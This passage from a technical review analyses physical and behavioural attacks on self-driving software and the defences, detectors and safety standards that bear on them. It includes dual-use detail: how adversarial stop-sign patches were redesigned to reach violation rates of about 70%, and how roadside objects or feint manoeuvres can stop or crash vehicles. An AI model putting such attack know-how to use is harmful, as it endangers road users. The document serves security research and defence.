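Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, attribute the result largely to physical properties that the attackers had ignored, such as acceleration and braking limits, steering rates and sensor positions. For a stop sign, the car's speed, its brakes and how long the tracker retains a sign it no longer detects matter much more than steering.

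Wang and colleagues also varied the braking rate and tracker settings for the YOLOv5 attack at 35 miles per hour. When the car braked at 6 metres per second squared, the attack failed under all three tracker settings. At 3.4 metres per second squared, the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Stopping at this lower rate takes about 36 metres, and at that distance YOLOv5 detected an unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames. Some of the failures to stop may therefore be due to the detector rather than the patch.

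### Redesigning the patch around the car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. Earlier designers had trained their patches as if every apparent size of the sign were equally common. For a sign of width L at distance D, a camera with focal length f sees a width of

s = fL / D

At constant speed, the car takes twice as long to go from 40 metres to 20 as from 20 to 10, though the sign doubles in apparent size both times. The number of frames in which the sign appears at size s is therefore proportional to 1/s². The new patches were trained on sizes drawn from this distribution, and only at distances where a missed detection could still affect the car.

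The table shows how often the YOLOv5 attack hid the sign before and after the redesign. At 35 miles per hour, the car has to react by the time it is about 20 metres from the sign.

| Distance to the sign | Original patch | Redesigned patch |
|---|---|---|
| 30–35 m | 96.1% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 15–20 m | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 4.3% |

At that speed, the new patch made the car run the sign every time, and the original never did. At 25 miles per hour, the car can brake much later, and the new patch failed until the researchers adjusted it further. It then worked in one run out of ten. Across all the settings they compared, the average violation rate rose from zero with the original patch to about 70% with the new one. So the first result shows that the original patches were badly designed for moving cars, and it gives little reason to expect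 better ones to fail.

The original attacks were also more successful against pedestrian detection. In simulation, a printed T-shirt from an earlier study led to a collision in about 47% of runs, and a redesigned one in about 82%. Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the pattern caused.

The simulated car relied on a camera alone, and another sensor might have caught some of the missed pedestrians. But the simulation deleted each detection independently, so it may have underestimated the attacks' effect if real misses cluster. Each setting also had only ten runs, and zero violations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

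An earlier test by Shen and colleagues, which involved several of the same researchers, had a similar outcome. They tried three stop-sign attacks in 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. Two attacks never made the car cross the line. The third hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres but succeeded only at 10 miles per hour, when the car moved slowly enough for the tracker to drop the sign.

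### A graph of how errors spread

Zhang, Luo and colleagues organize their survey of 121 papers around a system error propagation graph. Each node is a physical attack, an error in a component or a physical consequence such as a collision. Arrows connect the nodes, and each arrow has a condition that the error must meet to go further. A patch that hides a car might follow this path:

patch → missed camera detection → missed object after fusion → planning error → collision

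Every node also has a precision rating, which describes how closely the attacker can control the error, and a continuity rating, which describes how reliably the error lasts from frame to frame. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames can have at most medium continuity. Other ratings cover the error's size, its distance from the victim, and whether it changes over time.

| To cause | The error must |
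|---|---|
| A wrong detection after sensor fusion | Outweigh the data from the other sensors |
| A tracking error | Change over time and affect several frames, though not necessarily all |
| A prediction error | Change over time and affect every frame reliably |
| A planning error | Often, occur in a scene where it affects the victim's path |
| Braking or a collision | Appear close to a moving victim |

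The tracker protected the simulated car by keeping the stop sign in memory, but it can also turn a patchy false detection into a steady false track, which then meets the condition for a prediction error. In a demonstration on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues relabelled a nearby car as a motorcycle for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the prediction module to use, so the system had no forecast for that car.

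The distance condition is a particular obstacle for attackers who forge laser returns, because close objects produce dense, detailed returns that are hard to imitate.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a driving system. Real systems have extra rules, which can remove errors that look serious in a simpler test. For example, earlier studies attacked Apollo's neural predictor, but Apollo uses it only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, its forecast depends mainly on the lanes. Apollo also smooths an object's path before making a forecast, and may make no forecast for an object that moves too slowly.

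Two experts built each graph separately and then resolved their disagreements. Fifteen security researchers checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on every measure of correctness. Only 53% approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty. This is a limitation because a graph can show that an attack path exists but does not estimate how often an attack would succeed.

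### What changes when the manoeuvre is real

A genuine manoeuvre easily meets several of these conditions. The other car appears in every frame and all the sensors detect it, so filtering and fusion give much less protection than they do against a false signal. The attacker can also drive as close as the traffic allows without imitating a dense laser return.

Attacks on overcautious planners have an even shorter path. For the roadside objects that PlanFuzz tested, the graph goes directly from the physical object to the planning error, so the system has no earlier error to filter out, and the attack requires only a suitable scene.

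The mistake a real car causes can disappear while the car is still in view. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that it is much harder to keep a forecast badly wrong for three seconds than for a moment. Shen and colleagues, who in 2022 proposed using a real vehicle to attack prediction, also pointed out that the vehicle has to move at a plausible speed along an unbroken path. An attacker who can send false messages inside the target car's software has no such limits.

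Precision is the biggest practical difficulty. Zhang and colleagues doubt that drivers could accurately reproduce a path computed in advance. If two cars approach each other at 10 metres per second, a driver who acts 0.2 seconds late is 2 metres out of position. Acero's simulated attacks also failed in most trials when the weather or the commands changed slightly. A feint also requires the right neighbouring vehicles in the right lanes, and the attacker may have to wait a long time for them.

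An attacker may also need to know what software the victim's car is running. Computing a path against a neural predictor gains the attacker nothing if the car is using its lane-based predictor. According to Zhang and colleagues, the demonstration with cardboard beside a parked Tesla would have failed against Apollo, which would not have made a forecast for a stationary car. This criticism applies less to Acero and PlanFuzz because they test the driving software with its own rules in place.

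### From the simulator to the public road

| Setting | What the evidence shows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A simulated vehicle crashes or stops | Acero, AV-Fuzzer, PlanFuzz, the cruise-control attacks |
| Recorded data | Real software makes a wrong forecast or plan but cannot act on it | Attacks on trajectory prediction, the parked Tesla, the box and bin in a car park |
| Laboratory or test track | A physical machine moves wrongly | Drone crashes and robot-arm accidents, but no full-sized car |
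| Public road | A vehicle in service fails | Accidents, pranks and protests, but no clear attack of this kind on a vehicle |

A simulated car reacts to what happens, so an error can grow or fade as it would on the road, but the sensors, tyres and other drivers are artificial. A recording contains real, noisy sensor data, but the car in it cannot brake or swerve in response to the software. None of the experiments in the table had a full-sized car driving itself during the attack.

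Shen and colleagues checked how well a simulator reproduced camera detections of an attacked stop sign. Over 20 real drives, the average correlation between real and simulated detections was 0.75, which they consider good enough for such research. A correlation of 0.75 means that the simulation accounts for a little over half of the variation. The comparison also covers only how a sign looks to a camera, whereas an attack by manoeuvre depends more on how the cars handle and how nearby drivers respond.

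Cost is one reason for the lack of track tests. Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable vehicle at about $250,000, not including the test site. Trying to make the vehicle crash is also dangerous. Drones and robot arms are cheaper and safer to test, which may explain why they provide the best physical evidence.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched the literature for cases in which an attack on a deep-learning model made a whole vehicle fail. They started with 9,748 papers and ended with 21. They excluded most of the papers by journal, conference or title, so the small final number does not show that the other attacks failed. Of the 50 papers left for a full reading, 29 did not qualify, many because they did not test the attack on a working system or did not report how the vehicle behaved.

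The 21 attacks mostly involve printed patterns, painted or projected images, lasers and malware. In one, the attacker changes speed and position in ordinary ways, but only to trigger a backdoor planted during training. Acero and PlanFuzz do not appear, probably because they do not target a particular deep-learning model. The search also ended in January 2024.

### Easier ways to cause a crash

Using a feint to make a driverless car crash seems harder than ramming it or dropping a stone from a bridge. A feint needs the right traffic and often fails. The cruder attacks require no simulator or knowledge of the car's software, and they also work against human drivers.

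The usual reply is that the attacker may want to avoid blame. Insurance fraudsters already do this by braking suddenly in front of a chosen driver so that the collision looks like that driver's fault. A manoeuvre that makes a driverless car hit a third party could be even harder to trace to the attacker. Deniability is a plausible motive for a single crash, but it is a poor explanation for a long campaign because each attempt leaves another recording.

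The other reply is about scale, since one weakness may affect every car that runs the same software. This argument is weaker for manoeuvres than for ordinary computer attacks, because somebody has to be on the road for every attempt. It is much stronger for objects, because the attacker doesn't have to stay with them. If a box left beside a narrow lane stops one car, it may stop every later car with the same planner.

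So the objection is convincing for carefully timed crashes, at least while they remain this unreliable. It is weak for attacks that make cars stop, because leaving a box by the road is already about as easy as an attack can be, and so is moving a flowerpot in front of a household robot.

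## Detecting and withstanding attacks made of genuine behaviour

Most defences against sensor attacks look for signs that the data are false. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks that inject a signal into a sensor from attacks that alter the vehicle's surroundings. An injected signal can leave traces. For example, if a laser attack deletes an object from a LiDAR scan, the empty "shadow" behind the object may remain. A car that really drifts towards a lane marking leaves no such trace.

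Cryptography has the same limit. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which sets cybersecurity rules for approving new vehicle models, counters forged messages by requiring vehicles to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages they receive. Suppose the drifting car also broadcasts its position by radio with a valid digital signature. The signature proves that the message came from that car and that nobody altered it, but it doesn't show why the car is drifting. Even a perfect authenticity check would therefore pass every semantics-preserving attack.

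A defender can still look for unusual behaviour, or design the vehicle to stay safe whatever the other driver intends.

### Why most alarms would be false

Detecting unusual behaviour is difficult mainly because attacks are rare. Let r be the share of encounters that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless encounters that set it off. The probability that an alarm is real is

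d × r / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

Suppose one encounter in a million is an attack, and the detector catches 99% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each meet 1,000 other vehicles a day would have a million encounters daily. The detector would almost certainly catch the one attack expected each day, but it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

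Catching the last 1% of attacks would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a developer would need about three million harmless encounters without a false alarm.

Published detectors fall far short of that level. The acceleration test for misleading paths caught 88% of attacks but also flagged 27% of ordinary paths. At the same attack rate, it would raise about 300,000 false alarms for each attack it caught. That rate is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often such attacks occur.

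If false alarms were independent, a second alarm about the same car would raise the probability of an attack from one in a thousand to about one in two. False alarms probably aren't independent, because an impatient driver who sets off the detector once is likely to do it again.

Whether so many false alarms are tolerable depends on how the car responds to them. If it stops at every alarm, the detector causes a thousand needless stops for each attack, and anyone who learns what triggers it can make the car stop, which is a form of semantic denial of service. A false alarm does much less harm if the car only leaves a little more room or saves the recording.

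### Comparing appearance with movement

A defender can detect some attacks by comparing two kinds of evidence. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) tested this on uncrewed attack boats disguised as ordinary craft. Houthi forces have used fishing boats as camouflage in the Red Sea, and some attack boats have carried dummies to make them look crewed.

In the threat model, a port has a shore camera with a detector that classifies boats, and a radar that measures their movement. The attacker can change the boat's appearance and choose its course and speed, but cannot falsify the radar data. Adversarial patches were poor disguises. In digital tests with no added glare, spray or rough sea, patches hid the boat from the camera in 5% to 29% of attempts, depending on the detector and the attacker's access to it. None of 420 attempts made the detector label a hostile boat as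 harmless. The radar also still tracks a boat that the camera misses, and this mismatch exposes the boat. A physical disguise avoids the mismatch, so Reifschneider assumed that the camera had accepted the disguise and asked whether the boat's movement would expose it.

The defence uses two checks. One looks at the boat's speed v, and the other at its closing rate, the speed at which it gets nearer to the protected site:

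closing rate = v × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the boat's course and the direct line to the site. For a boat that looks like a pleasure craft, the speed check raises an alarm above 21.9 knots (41 kilometres per hour) and the closing-rate check above 10.9 knots (20 kilometres per hour). Reifschneider set these limits so that each check would flag about 5% of harmless approaches.

The tests use a week of position reports from vessels along the US coast in June 2023. No public recordings of attacks exist, so each test starts with a harmless boat's recorded approach and replaces the last part with a simulated attack. The table gives detection rates for boats disguised as pleasure craft that began their attack within 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometres) of the site.

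| Simulated attack | Speed check | Closing-rate check |
|---|---|---|
| Straight at 10 knots | 11% | 27% |
| Straight at 15 knots | 12% | 94% |
| Straight at 20 knots | 12% | 95% |
| Straight at 30 knots | 96% | 99% |
| 20 knots, 60 degrees off the direct line | 11% | 27% |
| 30 knots, 70 degrees off the direct line | 99% | 27% |

Most of the detections at 11%, 12% and 27% are false alarms, because the recorded harmless movement sets off the check at the same moment.

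Each check catches attacks that the other misses. A boat at 30 knots can keep its closing rate to about 10 knots by steering 70 degrees off the direct line, but the speed check catches it. To escape both checks, a boat has to keep both its speed and its closing rate low. It can head straight for the site at 10 knots, or spiral inwards at 20 knots while staying 60 degrees off the direct line. In the longest spiral, which began 12 nautical miles out and took 70 minutes, the checks together flagged one boat in 30.

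From 6 nautical miles, an attacker who stays below the closing-rate limit needs at least 31 minutes to reach the site, compared with 11 minutes for a straight run at 30 knots. The extra time helps the defender only if someone uses it to look more closely, because the checks raise no alarm during such an approach. An attacker can also spiral in slowly and turn towards the site for the last nautical mile. The closing-rate check usually detects the turn, but the median warning was half a minute, and about six seconds when the spiral began 12 nautical miles out.

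Comparing movement with the boat's apparent class contributed less than the study's title suggests. When Reifschneider applied one closing-rate limit to all classes, detection at 20 knots fell only from 95% to 90%. Most of the benefit came from measuring movement relative to the site. The attacker can also choose a disguise with looser limits. The closing-rate limit for fishing boats was 14.1 knots, so a boat disguised as one could head straight for the site at 14 knots and arrive from 6 nautical miles away in about 24 minutes.

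Reifschneider tested the checks on harmless traffic that had not been used to set their limits. At least one check raised an alarm in 4.9% of approaches overall and 12.3% of those by pleasure craft. If one pleasure craft in 10,000 were hostile, only about one alarm in 1,300 would be real. A port might accept that if the response to an alarm is to look through binoculars, but not if it is to open fire. Reifschneider recommends using the checks to prioritize alerts, not as the sole basis for intercepting a boat.

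The detection rates are also less certain than they look. The 121 main test cases came from only 56 recorded trips. The tests used transponder reports in place of radar and assumed that the system always matches radar tracks to camera detections correctly, which could be difficult in a crowded harbour.

These boats are not clear examples of semantics-preserving attacks, because a good physical disguise would deceive a human lookout too. The results are still relevant because the attacker's movement is genuine, and the checks restrict it without having to establish intent.

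Reifschneider built on PercepGuard, a defence from self-driving research that checks whether an object moves like the class a car's camera has assigned it. This can expose a patch that makes the software classify a car as a pedestrian. It would not expose a feint, because the attacking car looks and moves like a car. To detect an attack made of genuine behaviour, the check has to compare that behaviour with something the attacker has not arranged. Weckert's false traffic jam, for example, disappeared when another vehicle using Google Maps drove past. A camera might likewise show that a parked car's wheels are still while the tracker reports that the car is pulling out.

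### Remembering what a blocked view hides

Almost half of the distinct manoeuvres that Acero found worked by blocking the victim's view. A system that retains its observations from a few seconds earlier should be harder to attack this way. The survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) describes how a system can use past observations and motion cues to infer the presence of temporarily hidden objects.

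Developmental psychologists call this ability object permanence in infants. *BeyondSight* (2026) turns it into a formal requirement for a driving model. Let oᵢ(t) be 1 if the sensors detect road user i at time t and 0 if they don't. Then

if oᵢ(t) = 0 and oᵢ(t′) = 1 for some earlier t′, the model must still represent i at time t

*BeyondSight* treats a road user as hidden when no LiDAR or radar returns come from it. A cyclist who disappears behind a van therefore has to stay in the model's representation of the scene.

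This requirement doesn't cover a pedestrian who was behind the attacker's truck all along, because the model has no earlier detection to retain. It also applies only to road users, so it would not have helped openpilot keep track of the bend that another car hid from its camera. A map or a longer memory of the road layout might have helped.

A car can also keep a hidden pedestrian in memory more easily than it can work out where they are. After four seconds behind a van, a pedestrian who walks at 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within 6 metres of where they were last seen. If the car avoids that whole area, it may stop unnecessarily, and if it relies on a single predicted position, the prediction may be wrong.

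*iSEE* (2026) presents a model that learns to follow hidden objects and illustrates five ways its predictions fail. The predicted position can go the wrong way, move while the object stays still, or stay still while the object moves. The box marking the object can be too small, or the model can be following the wrong object when the right one disappears. An attacker could try to cause any of these errors, for example by changing speed while out of sight. The wrong-object error resembles Autoware's mistake with the police car, when it attached one car's forecast to another.

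Keeping objects in memory therefore creates a security risk as well as using computing power. An attacker can hide an obstacle from the car if it drops objects from memory too soon, but if it never drops them, someone can step into view near a crossing, leave unseen behind a parked van and keep the car waiting.

### Planning for more than one intention

A feint works by making the planner commit to a wrong forecast. One remedy is to improve the forecasts, but AdvDO's adversarial training made them worse in ordinary traffic. Another is to plan so that a wrong forecast does less damage.

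Suppose the car alongside has a 70% chance of staying in its lane and a 30% chance of moving over. A planner that uses only the likelier forecast drives on and may crash, while one that uses only the more dangerous forecast may brake hard unnecessarily. A contingency planner chooses a first action that leaves a safe continuation in both cases. It might brake gently at 2 metres per second squared for one second, which slows its own car by about 7 kilometres per hour, and then reassess. If the other car's movement was a feint, the braking delays the passengers only slightly.

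The planner needs forecasts that include the true intention, and it has to compute more plans. If five nearby cars could each do three things, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The planner has to ignore some of them, and an attacker would look for one of those. If the planner must instead be safe under every imaginable combination, it may freeze like the robot in a crowd.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, relies on limits to what other vehicles can do instead of forecasts of what they will do. For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

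v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ the speed of the car in front. ρ is the time the car behind takes to respond, and a is the most it might accelerate in that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front may brake at a rate of up to B.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of one second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then

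20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

That is a gap of nearly three seconds, where Acero's limit on time to collision would require none.

The formula could also have helped in the crash with the police car. If the Autoware car had approached at 10 metres per second, the safe distance to the stationary police car would have been 29 metres. An RSS check would have required braking at that distance, whatever movement the prediction module had predicted for the police car.

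RSS also requires cars not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on their right of way, to take care where visibility is poor, and to avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another. If everyone follows the rules and the assumed limits hold, no car causes a collision. The guarantee depends on correct perception, so it does not protect a car that never detects an obstacle.

This guarantee requires a long gap, which takes up road space. If the car behind could rely on braking at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4, the safe distance in the example would shrink from 56.5 metres to about 26, but the guarantee would fail on a wet road where the car cannot brake that hard. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into a long gap. A car driving 2 metres per second slower than the traffic needs 14 seconds to regain 28 metres, and an attacker can then cut in again, so the car stays safe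 but keeps falling back.

Neither contingency planning nor RSS helps a car that has stopped for a harmless box beside the road, because the car has not mispredicted anything. The car's own safety margins have to change. The PlanFuzz paper suggests, for example, buffers that vary with speed.

### Asking a person for help

A remote assistant can often see at once that a box is harmless and tell a stopped car to continue. This helps against semantic denial of service, because the car is standing still and a minute's delay rarely causes injury. It is of little use against a feint, because a car at 15 metres per second covers 75 metres in five seconds, and the crash would probably be over before the assistant understood the scene.

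The remote assistant needs a reliable radio link, enough camera views and permission to override the planner. An override can create new hazards, so the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers remote operation and assistance whenever they can affect safety.

Staffing is the main limit when many cars stop together. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs help once every five hours, and each request takes five minutes. On average this keeps about 17 assistants busy, so the operator employs 20. If 500 cars then stop at once, the last one waits

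500 × 5 / 20 = 125 minutes

Waymos blocked streets during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, which shows that many cars can run into trouble at once without an attack. An attacker could try to cause the same effect by placing objects on several busy routes.

If an assistant confirms that a box on a street is harmless, the operator could send that judgement to every car that passes. This would shorten the queue, but one mistake would affect many cars, and someone might move the box into the lane after the assistant had approved it.

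People also miss important events. In a simulated test cited by Reifschneider, two thirds of surveillance-camera operators missed one within their area of attention, and experienced staff did no better than novices. An assistant who has approved many harmless boxes may not look closely at the next one.

### Attacking the system before release

Developers can find some weaknesses by attacking their own systems first. ISO 21448, which covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), gives examples of SOTIF testing such as deliberately introducing conditions that might trigger a failure, running the software in simulation and driving on test tracks. It also has separate chapters on known and unknown scenarios. Tools such as Acero and PlanFuzz fit this process well because they search for scenes the designers did not think of.

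The tests need access to the complete software, a realistic simulator and a definition of failure that includes needless stops. If needless stops did not count as failures, a developer could pass every crash test by making the car more cautious. The evaluation of EnvTrap's consequence checker had a similar gap. Every attack scene should be paired with a harmless one in which the system has to continue as normal.

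In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri propose scoring defences on whether they run in real time, adapt to new threats, produce decisions that people can interpret, and use resources efficiently. False alarms are not on this list, though they may matter most for attacks made of genuine behaviour.

Passing a test suite is weaker evidence of security than it seems. If a system survives 10,000 randomly chosen scenes, a developer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.03% of scenes chosen the same way, but this bound doesn't cover scenes chosen by an attacker. Curran and colleagues describe defence research as a cycle in which each new defence is followed by a new attack, and few defences come with a proof. The Go programs likewise learned to resist one ring attack and then lost to a variation of it.

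Testing can still remove attacks that are easy to find. The search that found nine flaws in open-source planners took minutes, so a company that never runs such a search leaves flaws that others could easily find.

### Which standards cover a hostile but lawful manoeuvre

Two standards divide the problem between safety and security. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a sensor or algorithm performs poorly in an unusual scene. An overview in that standard assigns "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434, but it places foreseeable misuse by other road participants and the effects of a vehicle's surroundings within ISO 21448.

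An ordinary cut-in that confuses a driverless car therefore clearly falls under ISO 21448. It is less clear whether the standard still applies when the other driver intends harm. The standard excludes "cybersecurity threats" and feature abuse, which it defines as deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Feature abuse seems to concern people who misuse the automated system itself, and a driver in another car isn't using it. The physical hazard is the same with or without hostile intent, so the more natural reading is that the manufacturer has to deal with it either way. However, the scope doesn't require the manufacturer to assume that somebody will seek out the worst possible cut-in and repeat it.

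The ISO/SAE (2021) cybersecurity standard defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions that realizes a threat scenario. A threat scenario is a potential cause of compromise of an asset's "cybersecurity properties" that leads to harm. A hostile feint is deliberate, can cause harm and exploits a weakness, which the standard defines broadly enough to include a missing requirement. It is harder to identify which property a feint compromises, because the standard's examples are confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a feint does not steal, alter or block any data.

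Semantic denial of service fits better, because a car that will not move has lost the availability of its driving function. A feint that causes a crash fits only if "integrity" includes the correctness of the car's decisions. The definition allows this reading, since it defines a cybersecurity property as any attribute that can be worth protecting. A manufacturer could reasonably argue either way.

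UN Regulation 155 has legal force in the countries that apply it, whereas the ISO standards are voluntary. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guidance page from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes that the regulation's requirements map closely to the ISO/SAE standard. The regulation's long list of threats that manufacturers have to consider includes forged messages, swarms of fake vehicles, interference with sensors and a magnet held against a gearbox sensor, but no lawful manoeuvres or ordinary roadside objects. Its entries on denial of service concern floods of data and blocked messages.

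But the list is not exhaustive, because the manufacturer must also assess "any other relevant risk". UNECE defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm. An approval authority could use this wording to ask about hostile manoeuvres. A manufacturer might reply that the regulation protects against cyber threats to electronic components, and that a lane change is not a cyber threat. A footnote gives both the safety and the cybersecurity standards as examples of the specialist knowledge approval staff should have, so the same officials should at least be able to recognize the gap.

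The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, covers attacks on machine learning. A feint against a learned prediction module would fit best under evasion, the taxonomy's category for inputs that make a trained model err. An attack on the hand-written rules that PlanFuzz tests would not fit, because no learned model makes the mistake. The taxonomy provides a shared vocabulary and doesn't require manufacturers to do anything.

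Not every text therefore excludes a hostile lawful manoeuvre, but none mentions it explicitly. In practice, a company's safety team may leave the problem to the security team because the manoeuvre is deliberate, while the security team leaves it to the safety team because nobody broke into anything. Feng and colleagues point to a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, as a sign that standards bodies are bringing the two fields together. ISO lists ISO 21448 as due for revision, and the new version could explicitly assign responsibility for the problem.

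### What logs can show about intent

UNECE requires manufacturers to log data that help detect cyberattacks, to be able to analyse attempted attacks afterwards, and to report on their monitoring at least once a year. If a manufacturer doesn't count a feint as a cyberattack, its logs may not contain the data an investigator needs.

The log should include the raw sensor data around the event, the tracked objects, the forecasts with their probabilities, the plans the software evaluated and the software version. An investigator could then rerun the scene without the suspected attacker, as Acero's developers did with the police car. If the crash no longer happens, the other car's movement contributed to it, though the rerun does not reveal the driver's motive.

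Repeated manoeuvres are better evidence of an attack than a single one. Suppose ordinary drivers make a certain dangerous cut-in once in 10,000 encounters with driverless cars, and one car does it three times in 100 encounters. If the encounters were independent, the chance of an ordinary driver doing it at least three times would be about one in six million. That is still not proof, because a city has many drivers and some of them cut in habitually. But it would be hard to explain as bad driving if the manoeuvre closely matched one known to defeat a particular software version and the driver performed it only near cars running that version.

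To find repetition, an operator must match the same car across a whole fleet's recordings, and so must store the number plates and movements of many people who have done nothing wrong. UNECE requires monitoring of vehicle logs to respect the privacy rights of owners and drivers, particularly on consent, but the drivers of passing cars have not consented. Curran and colleagues warn that police and government bodies have already requested self-driving-car data without warrants.
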